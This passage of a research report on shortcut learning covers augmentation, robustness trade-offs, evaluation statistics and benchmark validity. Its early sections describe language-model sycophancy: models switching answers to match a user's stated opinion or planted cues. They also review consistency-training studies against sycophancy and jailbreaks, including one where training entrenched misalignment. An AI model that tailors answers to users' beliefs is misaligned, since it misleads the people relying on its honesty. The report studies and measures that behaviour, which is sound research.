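| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The shortcut disappeared well before the cue became uninformative. If this holds elsewhere, adding a cue to a modest number of counterexamples could be enough to prevent the shortcut. But the training runs were short, and the agent might still learn a weaker correlation in a longer one.

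The researchers' own remedy was to penalise each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. The penalty almost eliminated searches on maths problems, with or without a cue. They report its effect only on maths, so it is unclear whether the agent still searches when a factual question requires it.

### Training data against sycophancy

Sycophancy means adapting an answer to what the user seems to believe. The user's stated opinion is the spurious feature, and the simplest remedy is to train on synthetic data in which that opinion doesn't predict the correct answer. Mytsyk and colleagues compared this method, first published in 2023, with their own, which needs no correct answers. Their method rewards an answer for being more common among a model's responses than the model predicted in those responses. With this training, a model changed its answer under pressure 4% of the time,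 down from 23%. The method performed about as well as the synthetic data but needed much more computing.

Consistency training also avoids the need for correct answers. In the most common version, which *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes, the original model answers a plain question $x_0$. Training then teaches it to give the same answer *y* to versions of the question that include a user's opinion or another cue:

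$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{x \neq x_0} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to version *x*. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) starts with 4,998 multiple-choice questions and inserts a preference for each possible wrong answer to make 14,222 examples. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that this kind of training made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to irrelevant cues.

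In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested how far consistency training generalises. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four versions of it, using 1,213 questions preceded by a suggested answer. All four versions made the models follow wrong suggestions less often. On Gemma, two versions removed at least three-quarters of the suggestions' effect, and the other two removed about half.

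The training helped less with five kinds of cue it had not included, such as a misleading fact or a planted earlier answer. The ordinary version barely changed how often Llama followed them. Even the trained cue regained much of its influence when the researchers moved it. When it came at the end of the prompt, two versions removed less than a tenth of its effect on either model, and the ordinary version made Llama follow wrong suggestions more often than before. These results suggest that training should vary both the kind and the position of the cue, much as text classifiers need varied edits.

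After one kind of training, Gemma seemed to resist new cues, but this was partly because it now favored option D, which it chose for 54% of questions without a cue. A model that often answers D won't follow many cues that suggest A, B or C.

The models also stopped following correct suggestions, which in most cases lost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much influence as wrong ones. Randomising the habitat in wildlife photographs similarly removes useful information along with the bias. Whether this loss of influence is a fault depends on how often users know something the model doesn't. Changing the training answers according to whether the suggestion was correct mostly weakened the protection without making it more selective.

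Gupta and colleagues also examined a small set of components in the trained models that are known to carry suggestions to the answer. When they reset these components to the values they have when there is no cue, 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused disappeared, compared with at most 12% when they reset random components in the same layers. The training had weakened the influence of suggestions without removing the mechanism behind it. Consistency training can also make already sycophantic models more sycophantic, as it did in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), an experiment that Gupta and colleagues cite.

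## How much ordinary accuracy does robustness cost, and how should both be measured?

After consistency training, language models followed fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer correct ones. Image classifiers can similarly lose accuracy on data that resembles the training set, because a spurious feature often helps there. Part of this loss is unavoidable if the genuine features are too noisy to identify the label on their own. The rest comes from too little data or from the augmentation itself, and better methods can reduce it.

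### When the cost is unavoidable

Suppose the animal is clearly visible in 80% of the cow-and-camel photographs and too blurred to identify in the rest, whatever the background. Two models both recognise every clear animal. For the blurred ones, the first model relies on the background, while the second ignores it and guesses.

| | Uses background for blurred animals | Ignores background |
|---|---|---|
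| Expected background (95% of photographs) | 100% | 90% |
| Unexpected background (5%) | 80% | 90% |
| In-distribution accuracy | 99% | 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 80% | 90% |

Ignoring the background lowers in-distribution accuracy by 9 points, and no amount of training data would recover them, because the blurred photographs contain no other clue. The model that uses the background has higher average accuracy wherever backgrounds match the animal more than half the time. Ignoring the background therefore makes sense only if the match might reverse, or if errors on the rare subgroups matter more than those subgroups' share of the data.

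If every animal were clearly visible, both models could reach 100% accuracy, and ignoring the background would not lower it. Gao and colleagues' augmentations even raised scores at familiar places.

### Losing accuracy for lack of data

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the genuine features determine the label exactly. In their smallest example, the target *y* and the spurious feature *s* both depend on two genuine features:

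$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2, \qquad s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Many sets of weights fit it, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without *s*, the model predicts $2z_1$. With *s*, it splits the weight equally between $z_1$ and *s* and predicts $z_1 + s$, which equals $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$.

Neither model was trained on data in which $z_2$ varies. The model without *s* gives $z_2$ a weight of 0 and the model with *s* gives it a weight of α, while the true weight is 2. For a new example with $z_1 = z_2 = 1$, the right answer is 4 and the model without *s* predicts 2. If α is 1.5, the model with *s* predicts 3.5, which is much closer. If α is −1, it predicts 1, which is worse. The spurious feature reduces the error whenever α is between 0 and 4.

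Balancing the data doesn't settle the matter. If *Z* holds the genuine features of all the training examples, *S* their spurious features and *Y* their targets, the model gives *s* the weight

$$w = \frac{S^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} Y}{1 + S^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} S}$$

This weight depends on *Z*, so it can differ from zero even when *S* and *Y* are independent. Khani and Liang prove that removing *s* from balanced data can then raise or lower the error, depending on the genuine features. The proof assumes fewer training examples than features.

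They also trained small networks on 1,000 labelled CelebA photographs to recognise lipstick. One version received an extra input indicating whether the person wore earrings. The last column gives results for a remedy called self-training. The network with the earring input labels 50,000 more photographs, and a network without that input learns from them.

| Subgroup | Share of photographs | With earring input | Without it | Without it, self-trained |
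|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removing the input lowered average accuracy by one point, but accuracy rose 25.8 points in the smallest subgroup and fell 10.9 in another. Self-training recovered most of the lost point while keeping nearly all of the smallest subgroup's gain, so most of the average loss came from having too few labels. Full removal would have a larger effect than this experiment shows, because the earrings are still visible in the photographs.

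In a test of toxic comment detection, removing words such as "gay" and "black" lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%, and self-training recovered only about half of the loss. Khani and Liang point out that some comments are toxic only when they mention certain groups, so part of the loss is unavoidable. They also found biased labels, such as "username is gay" marked as toxic, which lower the measured accuracy of a model that correctly disagrees with them.

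### What balance costs on real benchmarks

*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) compares training on a random subset of a dataset with training on a subset that contains equal subgroups. The accuracies show how much the price varies:

| Dataset | Worst group, random | Worst group, balanced | Average, random | Average, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
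| Coloured digits | 0.0% | 95.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| MetaShift | 55.4% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 87.5% |
| Waterbirds | 44.7% | 89.0% | 95.3% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars (one version) | 44.4% | 52.8% | 75.5% | 60.5% |

Balance did not lower accuracy on the digits, and it raised both average and worst-group accuracy on MetaShift. On UrbanCars, it raised worst-group accuracy by 8.4 points but lowered average accuracy by 15. Much of that loss is probably avoidable, because Alavi's exact edits achieved 94.1% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, which would be impossible if the cars themselves were hard to tell apart.

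### Damage done by the augmentation

An augmentation can also lower accuracy by distorting images or making their labels wrong, which is probably why EfficientNet's F1 dropped in the skin-lesion study.

The best-studied case is random cropping, a generic augmentation. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and varied the minimum crop size from the whole picture down to 8% of it. Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy but lowered it on "barn spider" from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%, averaged over 20 networks. The damage also carried over when the researchers reused the networks' features to recognise 10,000 species, with accuracy on one species falling from 70% to 30%.

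Their explanation is that a crop can remove whatever the label refers to. They prove that if an augmentation changes the correct label of some examples but keeps the old one, a model that fits every example perfectly must learn a wrong rule. A false accept in targeted augmentation has the same effect. But weight decay, which penalises large weights and doesn't alter the pictures, also helped some classes and harmed others, so wrong labels can't be the whole explanation.

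Few classes suffered this badly. For 2.6% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Balestriero and colleagues rejected, at 99% confidence, the hypothesis that cropping had helped. Chance alone would lead to rejection for at most about 1% of classes.

Some of the apparent damage from augmentation came from ImageNet's labels. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) rescored the predictions with labels that allow more than one correct answer per image. Accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes fell by 5% under the original labels but only 1% under the new ones. Some of the supposed errors involved pairs of classes such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which people can't reliably tell apart.

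The remaining errors often involved two classes that cropping made more alike. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, which teaches the network to label pictures of wheels "car". The remedy is to crop pictures of cars less, rather than pictures of wheels. Kirichenko and colleagues found the 50 classes for which strong cropping had added the most false positives (pictures wrongly assigned to the class). For each class, they chose the crop size that minimised false positives and missed pictures together.

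| Cropping | All classes | 50 most harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Mild for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| None for classes that it harms | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Adjusted for classes with more false positives | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

Adjusting the cropping recovered 2.4 points of accuracy in the harmed classes and lowered average accuracy by 0.1 points. The researchers appear to have chosen the crop sizes on the same validation images they used for these scores, so the gain may be slightly overstated. Leaving the harmed classes uncropped made their accuracy much worse, because crops of car images could still look like wheels.

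*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the finding to generic augmentations that blend pictures. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a method that reduces the gaps between classes on five datasets.

### A benchmark of 20 methods

Yang and colleagues' *Change is Hard* compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets of pictures, text and medical records, with more than 10,000 models trained in total. For each method and dataset, the researchers tried 16 random combinations of settings, then retrained the model using the best combination and three random seeds.

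Without subgroup labels, the methods improved worst-group accuracy mainly on datasets dominated by spurious correlations or unequal class sizes. They barely helped when an attribute was simply rare, and they did slightly worse than standard training when the test data contained attributes absent from the training data. Across all the datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9% for standard training and 66.2% for DFR, the best method.

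Mixup, a generic technique that blends pairs of examples, is the only method classified as data augmentation in the benchmark, and it averaged 60.0%. The results therefore provide little evidence about targeted augmentation, but the researchers' analysis of measures applies to any method.

They found that worst-group accuracy tends to rise with average group accuracy (also called adjusted accuracy) but tends to fall as worst-case precision (the lowest precision for any class) rises.

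An invented test set of 1,000 skin lesions shows how this can happen. The table gives a classifier's predictions before and after a treatment that stops it from relying on frames.

| Subgroup | Images | Called malignant, before | Called benign, before | Called malignant, after | Called benign, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, frame | 80 | 72 | 8 | 68 | 12 |
| Malignant, no frame | 20 | 8 | 12 | 17 | 3 |
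| Benign, frame | 100 | 20 | 80 | 15 | 85 |
| Benign, no frame | 800 | 16 | 784 | 80 | 720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 116 | 884 | 180 | 820 |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 40% to 85%, and adjusted accuracy from 77% to 86%, but in-distribution accuracy falls from 94.4% to 89.0%. With the treatment, the model correctly labels 85 lesions as malignant, up from 80, but its false alarms rise from 36 to 95, so precision falls from 69% to 47%.

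The false alarms come from the largest subgroup, where accuracy fell by only 8 points but 64 more patients were misclassified. Subgroup size affects precision but not worst-group accuracy.

This trade-off is not mathematically necessary, although Yang and colleagues call it fundamental. If accuracy on benign lesions without frames had stayed at 98%, the same treatment would have raised precision to 73%.

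### Do benchmarks agree?

A method that ranks first on one benchmark may do badly on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, reanalysed the *Change is Hard* results and found that DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second worst on NICO++, a collection of images of objects in different settings.

They propose three tests for a benchmark. Standard training should do much worse on some subgroups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose similar problems should rank methods similarly. To compare the problems, they measure how much better a reweighted model explains the labels of the worst subgroup than a standard model does:

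$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of worst subgroup} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of worst subgroup} \mid \text{standard model})}$$

A high *K* means the spurious feature causes much of the difficulty. *K* was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 0.18 for MetaShift and −0.47 for NICO++, so most of the difficulty of NICO++ has other causes. ImageNetBG, which tests object recognition on changed backgrounds, failed all three tests, and MultiNLI failed the last one. That test is the least certain of the three because it fits trends to only a handful of benchmarks.

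Bell and colleagues advise developers to calculate *K* for their own data and trust the benchmark whose *K* is closest. This requires subgroup labels, but it is better than averaging results from benchmarks that measure different things.

Even scores reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable. Standard training scored 82.1% on MetaShift's worst subgroup in *Change is Hard*, but 67.0% in the DDB study of generated images. Such a large gap suggests that the two studies used different versions of the dataset.

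### How many test examples are enough?

Rare subgroups are often rare in the test set too, which makes worst-group accuracy noisy. If a model's true accuracy on a subgroup is *p*, the standard error of its measured accuracy on *n* independent examples is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 80% on 50 examples, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way, which is larger than many of the differences between published methods. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 1,540 examples.

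Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on each of four subgroups, and each subgroup has 50 test examples. The lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 74%, purely by chance. Choosing the best of many models makes measured accuracy too high. If a developer tests 16 models that are all 80% accurate on one subgroup, using 50 examples, the best score will average about 90%, assuming the models' errors are independent. Real models share many of their errors, so the overestimate is usually smaller.

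In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, the smallest subgroup in the hair-colour test had 165 pictures. On the symmetric version of the test, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy was 3.7 points higher than CFKD's. If both scores come from that subgroup, each has a standard error of about 3.9 points, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

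Training with several random seeds measures a different kind of variation, the variation between training runs. In *Change is Hard*, standard training on Waterbirds averaged 69.1% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so a single run could easily have made a rival method look good or bad. But extra seeds don't make up for a small test set, because every model is tested on the same few pictures.

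### Choosing a model without looking at the answers

Even methods that train without subgroup labels, such as JTT, often need those labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used subgroup labels to select the final model for every method it compared.

Yang and colleagues measured how much this information helps. On six datasets, choosing when to stop training by overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points compared with choosing by worst-group accuracy. Choosing by accuracy on the worst class, which requires only ordinary labels, lowered it by 1.8 points.

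Worst-class accuracy, however, fails to reveal the bias when it affects both classes equally. The first cow-and-camel model in this report was 40% accurate on cows on sand, but 93.2% accurate on cows overall and 94.2% on camels. A model with 90% accuracy in every subgroup would have lower worst-class accuracy than this one.

This happened with Delzer and Bender's artificial Squares data. Their uncorrected network misclassified five of 200 validation images, for an accuracy of 97.5%. With 100 images in each class, accuracy on the worst class was at least 95%, yet accuracy on the worst subgroup of the test set was 1.8%. In such cases, developers need some subgroup labels or a direct test of the artefact, such as counterfactual bias insertion.

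### Setting up a fair comparison

To test whether 900 edited pictures improve the cow-and-camel classifier, a developer could train these four versions:

- the 1,000 original photographs with standard training
- the same photographs with reweighting
- the originals plus the 900 edits
- 1,900 ordinary photographs with the original proportions

The last version is an equal-sized control like the one Huang and colleagues used for text. Kirichenko and colleagues also recommend training a model with milder augmentation and comparing missed examples and false positives in each class, which can reveal damage that doesn't show up in average accuracy.

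Every version should get the same number of trial settings, the same validation labels and several random seeds. The developer should make all choices on validation data and use the test set only once. If the validation set has subgroup labels, the developer should report that, even for a method that didn't use them in training.

The test set needs many more rare examples than a random sample would provide. Cows on sand make up 2.5% of the photographs, so finding 1,540 of them at random would mean collecting about 61,600 photographs. It takes less work to collect equal numbers from each subgroup, then calculate in-distribution accuracy by weighting each subgroup's accuracy by its natural share. Precision needs the same weights, because a test set with equal subgroups would otherwise make false alarms from a large subgroup look rarer than they are.

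Published results should list the accuracy and number of test examples for every subgroup, with in-distribution and worst-group accuracy side by side. Readers can then weight the subgroups to suit their own setting. For example, a clinic that sees mostly benign lesions without frames could work out how many false alarms to expect from the treated classifier before adopting it.

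## Do the gains hold under shifts the augmentation was not built for?

Most of the evidence for targeted augmentation comes from the easiest kind of test, which covers only the shift the augmentation was built for. For example, testing a classifier on equal numbers of cows and camels, on grass and on sand, shows how well it handles those two backgrounds, but not how it handles cows on snow or a watermark that nobody noticed.

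### Three tests of increasing difficulty

| What changes after training | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| How often the known feature matches the label | Most cows now stand on sand | Waterbirds, CelebA, UrbanCars, coloured digits |
| The values of the known feature | Cows stand on snow | Camelyon17, iWildCam, BirdCalls |
| Which feature is spurious | The pictures carry a misleading watermark | ImageNet-W, UrbanCars with only one cue treated |

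Worst-group accuracy gives a guarantee for the first test. If subgroup *g* makes up a share $\beta_g$ of the new data, then

$$\sum_g \beta_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g(f) \;\geq\; \min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$$

A model with 90% worst-group accuracy gets at least 90% right on any mix of the same subgroups, as long as the pictures within each subgroup don't change. The guarantee doesn't cover cows on snow, which belong to none of the subgroups.

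*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows why the first test is hard. Colour was positively correlated with the label in two sets of digits and negatively correlated in a third, where the baseline methods did poorly. Adding another training set with a positive correlation didn't solve the problem, but adding one with a negative correlation brought accuracy on the worst set much closer to the typical level. Targeted augmentation supplies counterexamples like those in the added negative set.

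More training data can also make the first test easier. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), a model given standard training on 500 coloured digits was 13 points less accurate after the shift than one trained on grey digits. With 2,000 digits, the difference was 3 points. The paper argues that benchmarks such as Waterbirds have a simple spurious signal that changes strongly, while differences between real places can be subtle and involve many features.

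For the second test, Gao and colleagues' stain-colour and copy-and-paste augmentations helped on data from new hospitals, cameras and microphones, but the researchers knew which feature would vary.

The third test is the hardest, because correcting for one cue can increase reliance on another, as Li and colleagues found on UrbanCars. One possible preparation is to train on many kinds of spurious feature. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tries this with Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two models that answer questions about images. It fine-tunes them on 80% of the types of spurious correlation and tests them on the rest. As the share of spurious examples in the fine-tuning data rose, both models improved on the unseen types, which suggests that variety helps against new cues, but they got worse on ordinary pictures.

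### Generated images at new hospitals

A new hospital can differ from the training hospitals in its patients, its equipment and how common each disease is. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) tested whether generated images help when several of these change at once.

They trained a diffusion model on labelled images and, in some cases, unlabelled ones. The model took the disease as an input and, in some versions, the patient's sex or the hospital. They used it to generate equal numbers of images for each sex or hospital, keeping the original proportions of diseases, and then trained a classifier on the real and generated images together. This balances subgroups with new examples, so it needs no list of artefacts.

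| Images | New site | Result at the new site, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer tissue (Camelyon17) | A hospital absent from training | Accuracy up 48.5%, with colour augmentation added |
| Chest X-rays | ChestX-ray14, after training on CheXpert | Average area under the ROC curve up 5.2%, gap between the sexes down 44.6% |
| Skin photographs | Australia, after training on US patients | Detection of high-risk conditions up 63.5%, gap between the sexes 7.5 times smaller |

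The increases for tissue and X-rays are relative, so an area under the curve of 0.75 would rise to about 0.79.

On tissue, colour augmentation, a much simpler technique, provided most of the gain. The combined method was only 3.2% better than colour augmentation alone, which implies that colour augmentation raised accuracy by about 44% (1.485 / 1.032 = 1.44). The generated images did more to even out accuracy across the training hospitals, where the combined method reduced the gap by 20 percentage points.

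The skin result is the largest but also the least representative. Ktena and colleagues obtained it after cutting one sex to at most 100 training images. That sex was over-represented in the Australian test set, so part of the improvement reflects a change in proportions, which is the first kind of test. Detection improved by only 27.3% on familiar data. The generator had also trained on unlabelled images from Australia and Colombia, so Australia was not a completely new site for it.

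The chest X-rays are a cleaner test because neither the generator nor the classifier saw any images from the new source. The average gain on that source was modest, but larger than on familiar data. For enlarged hearts, a classifier trained only on generated images improved the area under the curve by 21.1%. The gap between racial groups fell by 31.7% on familiar data, but the new dataset had no race labels, so it is unclear whether this reduction carries over.

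### Later evidence on medical images

Later studies agree only partly. *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* (2025) reports that generated bone scans improved generalisation when data was scarce, and its tests included scans from outside sources. Every version of its classifier already used standard augmentation and oversampling, so the generated scans gave a benefit beyond what those methods provided.

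More generated images don't necessarily help at a familiar hospital. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* added up to 565,000 generated chest X-rays to 66,000 real ones. The area under the ROC curve on familiar data was 0.770, compared with 0.772 for real data alone, which is well within the margin of error. The researchers therefore looked for better ways to use generated scans than mixing them with real ones.

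*Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (Rehman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports better classification and smaller gaps between demographic groups with about 84,000 generated scans. Each disease label had 6,000 scans, but only about a tenth of all the scans had demographic labels. The smaller gaps may therefore come as much from balancing the diseases as from balancing the demographic groups.

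The strongest contrary evidence concerns a remedy other than augmentation. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) examined classifiers that used age, sex or race as a shortcut. Removing these shortcuts narrowed the gaps between groups on familiar data and maintained overall performance, but the fairness gains did not transfer to new sites. Ktena and colleagues measured the sex gap for X-rays at only one new source, so their result doesn't rule out the same problem elsewhere.

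A generator can also copy features of the hospital that supplied its training images. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, warns that the generator may amplify traces of a site's equipment while appearing to add variety. The review recommends splitting patients into training and test groups before training the generator, then testing the classifier on real patients from other sites.

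### How retraining can restore a bias

Developers often train a model further after correcting it, for instance to adapt it to a particular hospital. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the correction survives this further training.

They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and laid a faint texture over each picture. Every texture belonged to one class and matched the object with probability *p*. With ten classes, the information that the texture gives about the label, in bits, is

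$$p\,\log_2(10p) + (1-p)\,\log_2\frac{10\,(1-p)}{9}$$

If texture matches the label with probability *p*, the mutual information between texture and label is 0 bits at *p* = 0.10, where matches occur only by chance, 1.72 bits at *p* = 0.75 and 3.32 bits at *p* = 1. Lowering *p* to 0.10 breaks the link between texture and label, as targeted augmentation does.

In one experiment, the researchers trained only a simple classifier on the fixed features of six pretrained networks and, for comparison, on raw pixels. In another, they trained two whole networks, then fine-tuned them on pictures where the texture was highly predictive. The table shows accuracy on conflict pictures, whose texture belongs to the wrong class.

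| *p* in the first training | Fixed features | Whole networks, before fine-tuning | After 1 pass of fine-tuning | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 56.9% | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 55.2% | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.50 | 50.8% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 44.9% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 1.00 | 11.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Breaking the link worked, but a single pass through biased data removed most of the benefit. The networks trained at *p* = 0.10 chose the texture's class for 6.8% of conflict pictures before that pass and 82.7% after it.

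The bias sometimes returns more slowly. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, a small network first trained at *p* = 0.25 still got 63.3% of conflict pictures right after one pass of biased fine-tuning, while one trained at *p* = 0.75 got only 12.5% right. The CIFAR-10 networks were poor at recognising the objects to begin with, which may have made them quicker to rely on the texture.

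Freezing a network's features is not enough to stop a classifier from relying on texture. When the texture matched every label, classifiers on frozen features also failed on conflict pictures, where their accuracy fell to 11.4%. However, when a quarter of the textures were wrong, their accuracy was only about a fifth lower than at *p* = 0.10, while the whole networks' accuracy was about 70% lower even before fine-tuning. Good pretrained features may thus reduce the number of counterexamples needed.

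Lowering image quality didn't help as long as the texture still matched the label. Accuracy on pictures like the training data can hide this. On features from one pretrained transformer, a classifier trained at *p* = 0.50 scored 89.4% on pictures like its training data and 72.5% on conflict pictures. One trained on degraded pictures with perfectly matching textures scored 89.1% and 3.7%.

A developer who retrains a corrected model should therefore keep using the augmentation and test for the artefact again afterwards. Park and colleagues used artificial textures and made them highly predictive during fine-tuning, so their results don't show how fast a weaker, natural bias would return.

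### Do benchmarks test for spurious features at all?

Even a test at new places may not reveal reliance on a spurious feature. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets with pictures from different sources, and found that carefully tuned standard training did as well as methods designed for unfamiliar sources. Miller and colleagues then found that models that were more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate on new data too. One interpretation is that spurious features seldom do much harm in practice.

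Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the problem is instead with the benchmarks, because most of the new test sets don't change the spurious correlations in a way that hurts a model that relies on them.

The earlier example with blurred animals shows how this happens. The animal is clear in 80% of the pictures. Suppose a model uses the background for a share *u* of the blurred ones and guesses the rest. If the background matches the animal at rate *m*, the model's accuracy is

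$$\mathrm{Acc}(m) = 0.9 + 0.2\,u\,(m - 0.5)$$

| Match rate *m* | Ignores background (*u* = 0) | Uses it for half the blurred pictures (*u* = 0.5) | Always uses it for blurred pictures (*u* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (training data) | 90% | 94.5% | 99% |
| 80% (new place A) | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 20% (new place B) | 90% | 87% | 84% |

At place A, the models rank in the same order as on the training data, and correcting the bias lowers accuracy. The corrected model scores higher only at place B, where the link reverses. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, similarly requires that the spurious correlation in a useful benchmark reverse or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

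Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A classifier that relies on the tubes could score well at any hospital that also X-rays treated patients, but it would miss untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found only a few datasets that meet their conditions. They suggest building more datasets from events that change correlations naturally, such as a pandemic.

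### Failures hidden in an average

A benchmark can also contain harmful shifts that disappear in its average score. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and searched for test examples on which the better models do worse. If $s_j$ is the weight on example *j* and *S* the number of examples wanted, the search minimises

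$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{familiar}},\, \mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\text{new}}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The first term is the correlation across models between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the selected new examples. The second term keeps the selection at the chosen size. The table gives the largest selection for which the correlation was about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Selected examples | Share of the new test data |
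|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, one test hospital | 60,000 | 41% |
| Terra Incognita (camera-trap pictures) | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (objects in different artistic styles) | 250 | 6% |

For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on all the new data and −0.60 on the selected 55,000 scans. The researchers tested each selection on models they hadn't used to find it. The pattern held, but it was weaker when those models had different architectures. The correlation was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the difficulty of the examples doesn't explain the pattern.

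The selections still don't prove that a spurious feature caused the failures. If the new hospital defines a disease differently, a model that has learned the training hospitals' definition better will also do worse on the disputed cases. The selected X-rays differed from the rest in the patients' sex and race and in how often they showed certain conditions, but these differences only suggest possible causes.

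Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic objection, that a correlation is arguably not spurious if it still helps on average at new places. But such a correlation can still worsen diagnoses for a particular group of patients, so developers who care about that group need to test the model on it separately.

### Why one new test set isn't enough

Success on one new dataset may not carry over to another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) follows language models through fine-tuning and compares their scores on several new test sets. Two such scores can rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. The researchers therefore remove the part of each score that familiar-data performance predicts. In the simplest linear case, the remaining correlation between test sets *A* and *B*, given familiar-data performance *I*, is

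$$r_{AB\cdot I} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AI}\,r_{BI}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AI}^2)(1-r_{BI}^2)}}$$

If *A* and *B* have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and 0.9 with *I*, the correlation between them after controlling for *I* is −0.05, so once *I* is known, progress on one barely helps predict progress on the other. In the study, these remaining correlations were positive for some pairs of test sets and negative for others, and the sign for the same pair could differ between models.

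In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores on new test sets reflect reliance on known shortcuts in question answering, such as choosing an answer because it is close to words from the question. They ranked models trained on SQuAD by their scores on each test set, and again by how much accuracy they lost when the shortcuts didn't work. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.75 for NewsQA, 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. Agreement for SQuAD's own validation data was 0.70, higher than for SearchQA or NaturalQuestions. The comparison covers few models, so small differences mean little.

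Datasets from different sources can share the same shortcuts. A model trained on TriviaQA lost nearly five times as much accuracy without SQuAD's shortcuts as a model trained on SQuAD. Even NewsQA, whose ranking of models agreed fairly well overall, put first a model that relied on shortcuts 23% more. For a known artefact, testing the model on examples where the artefact points to the wrong answer is therefore more informative than a high score on an unfamiliar dataset.
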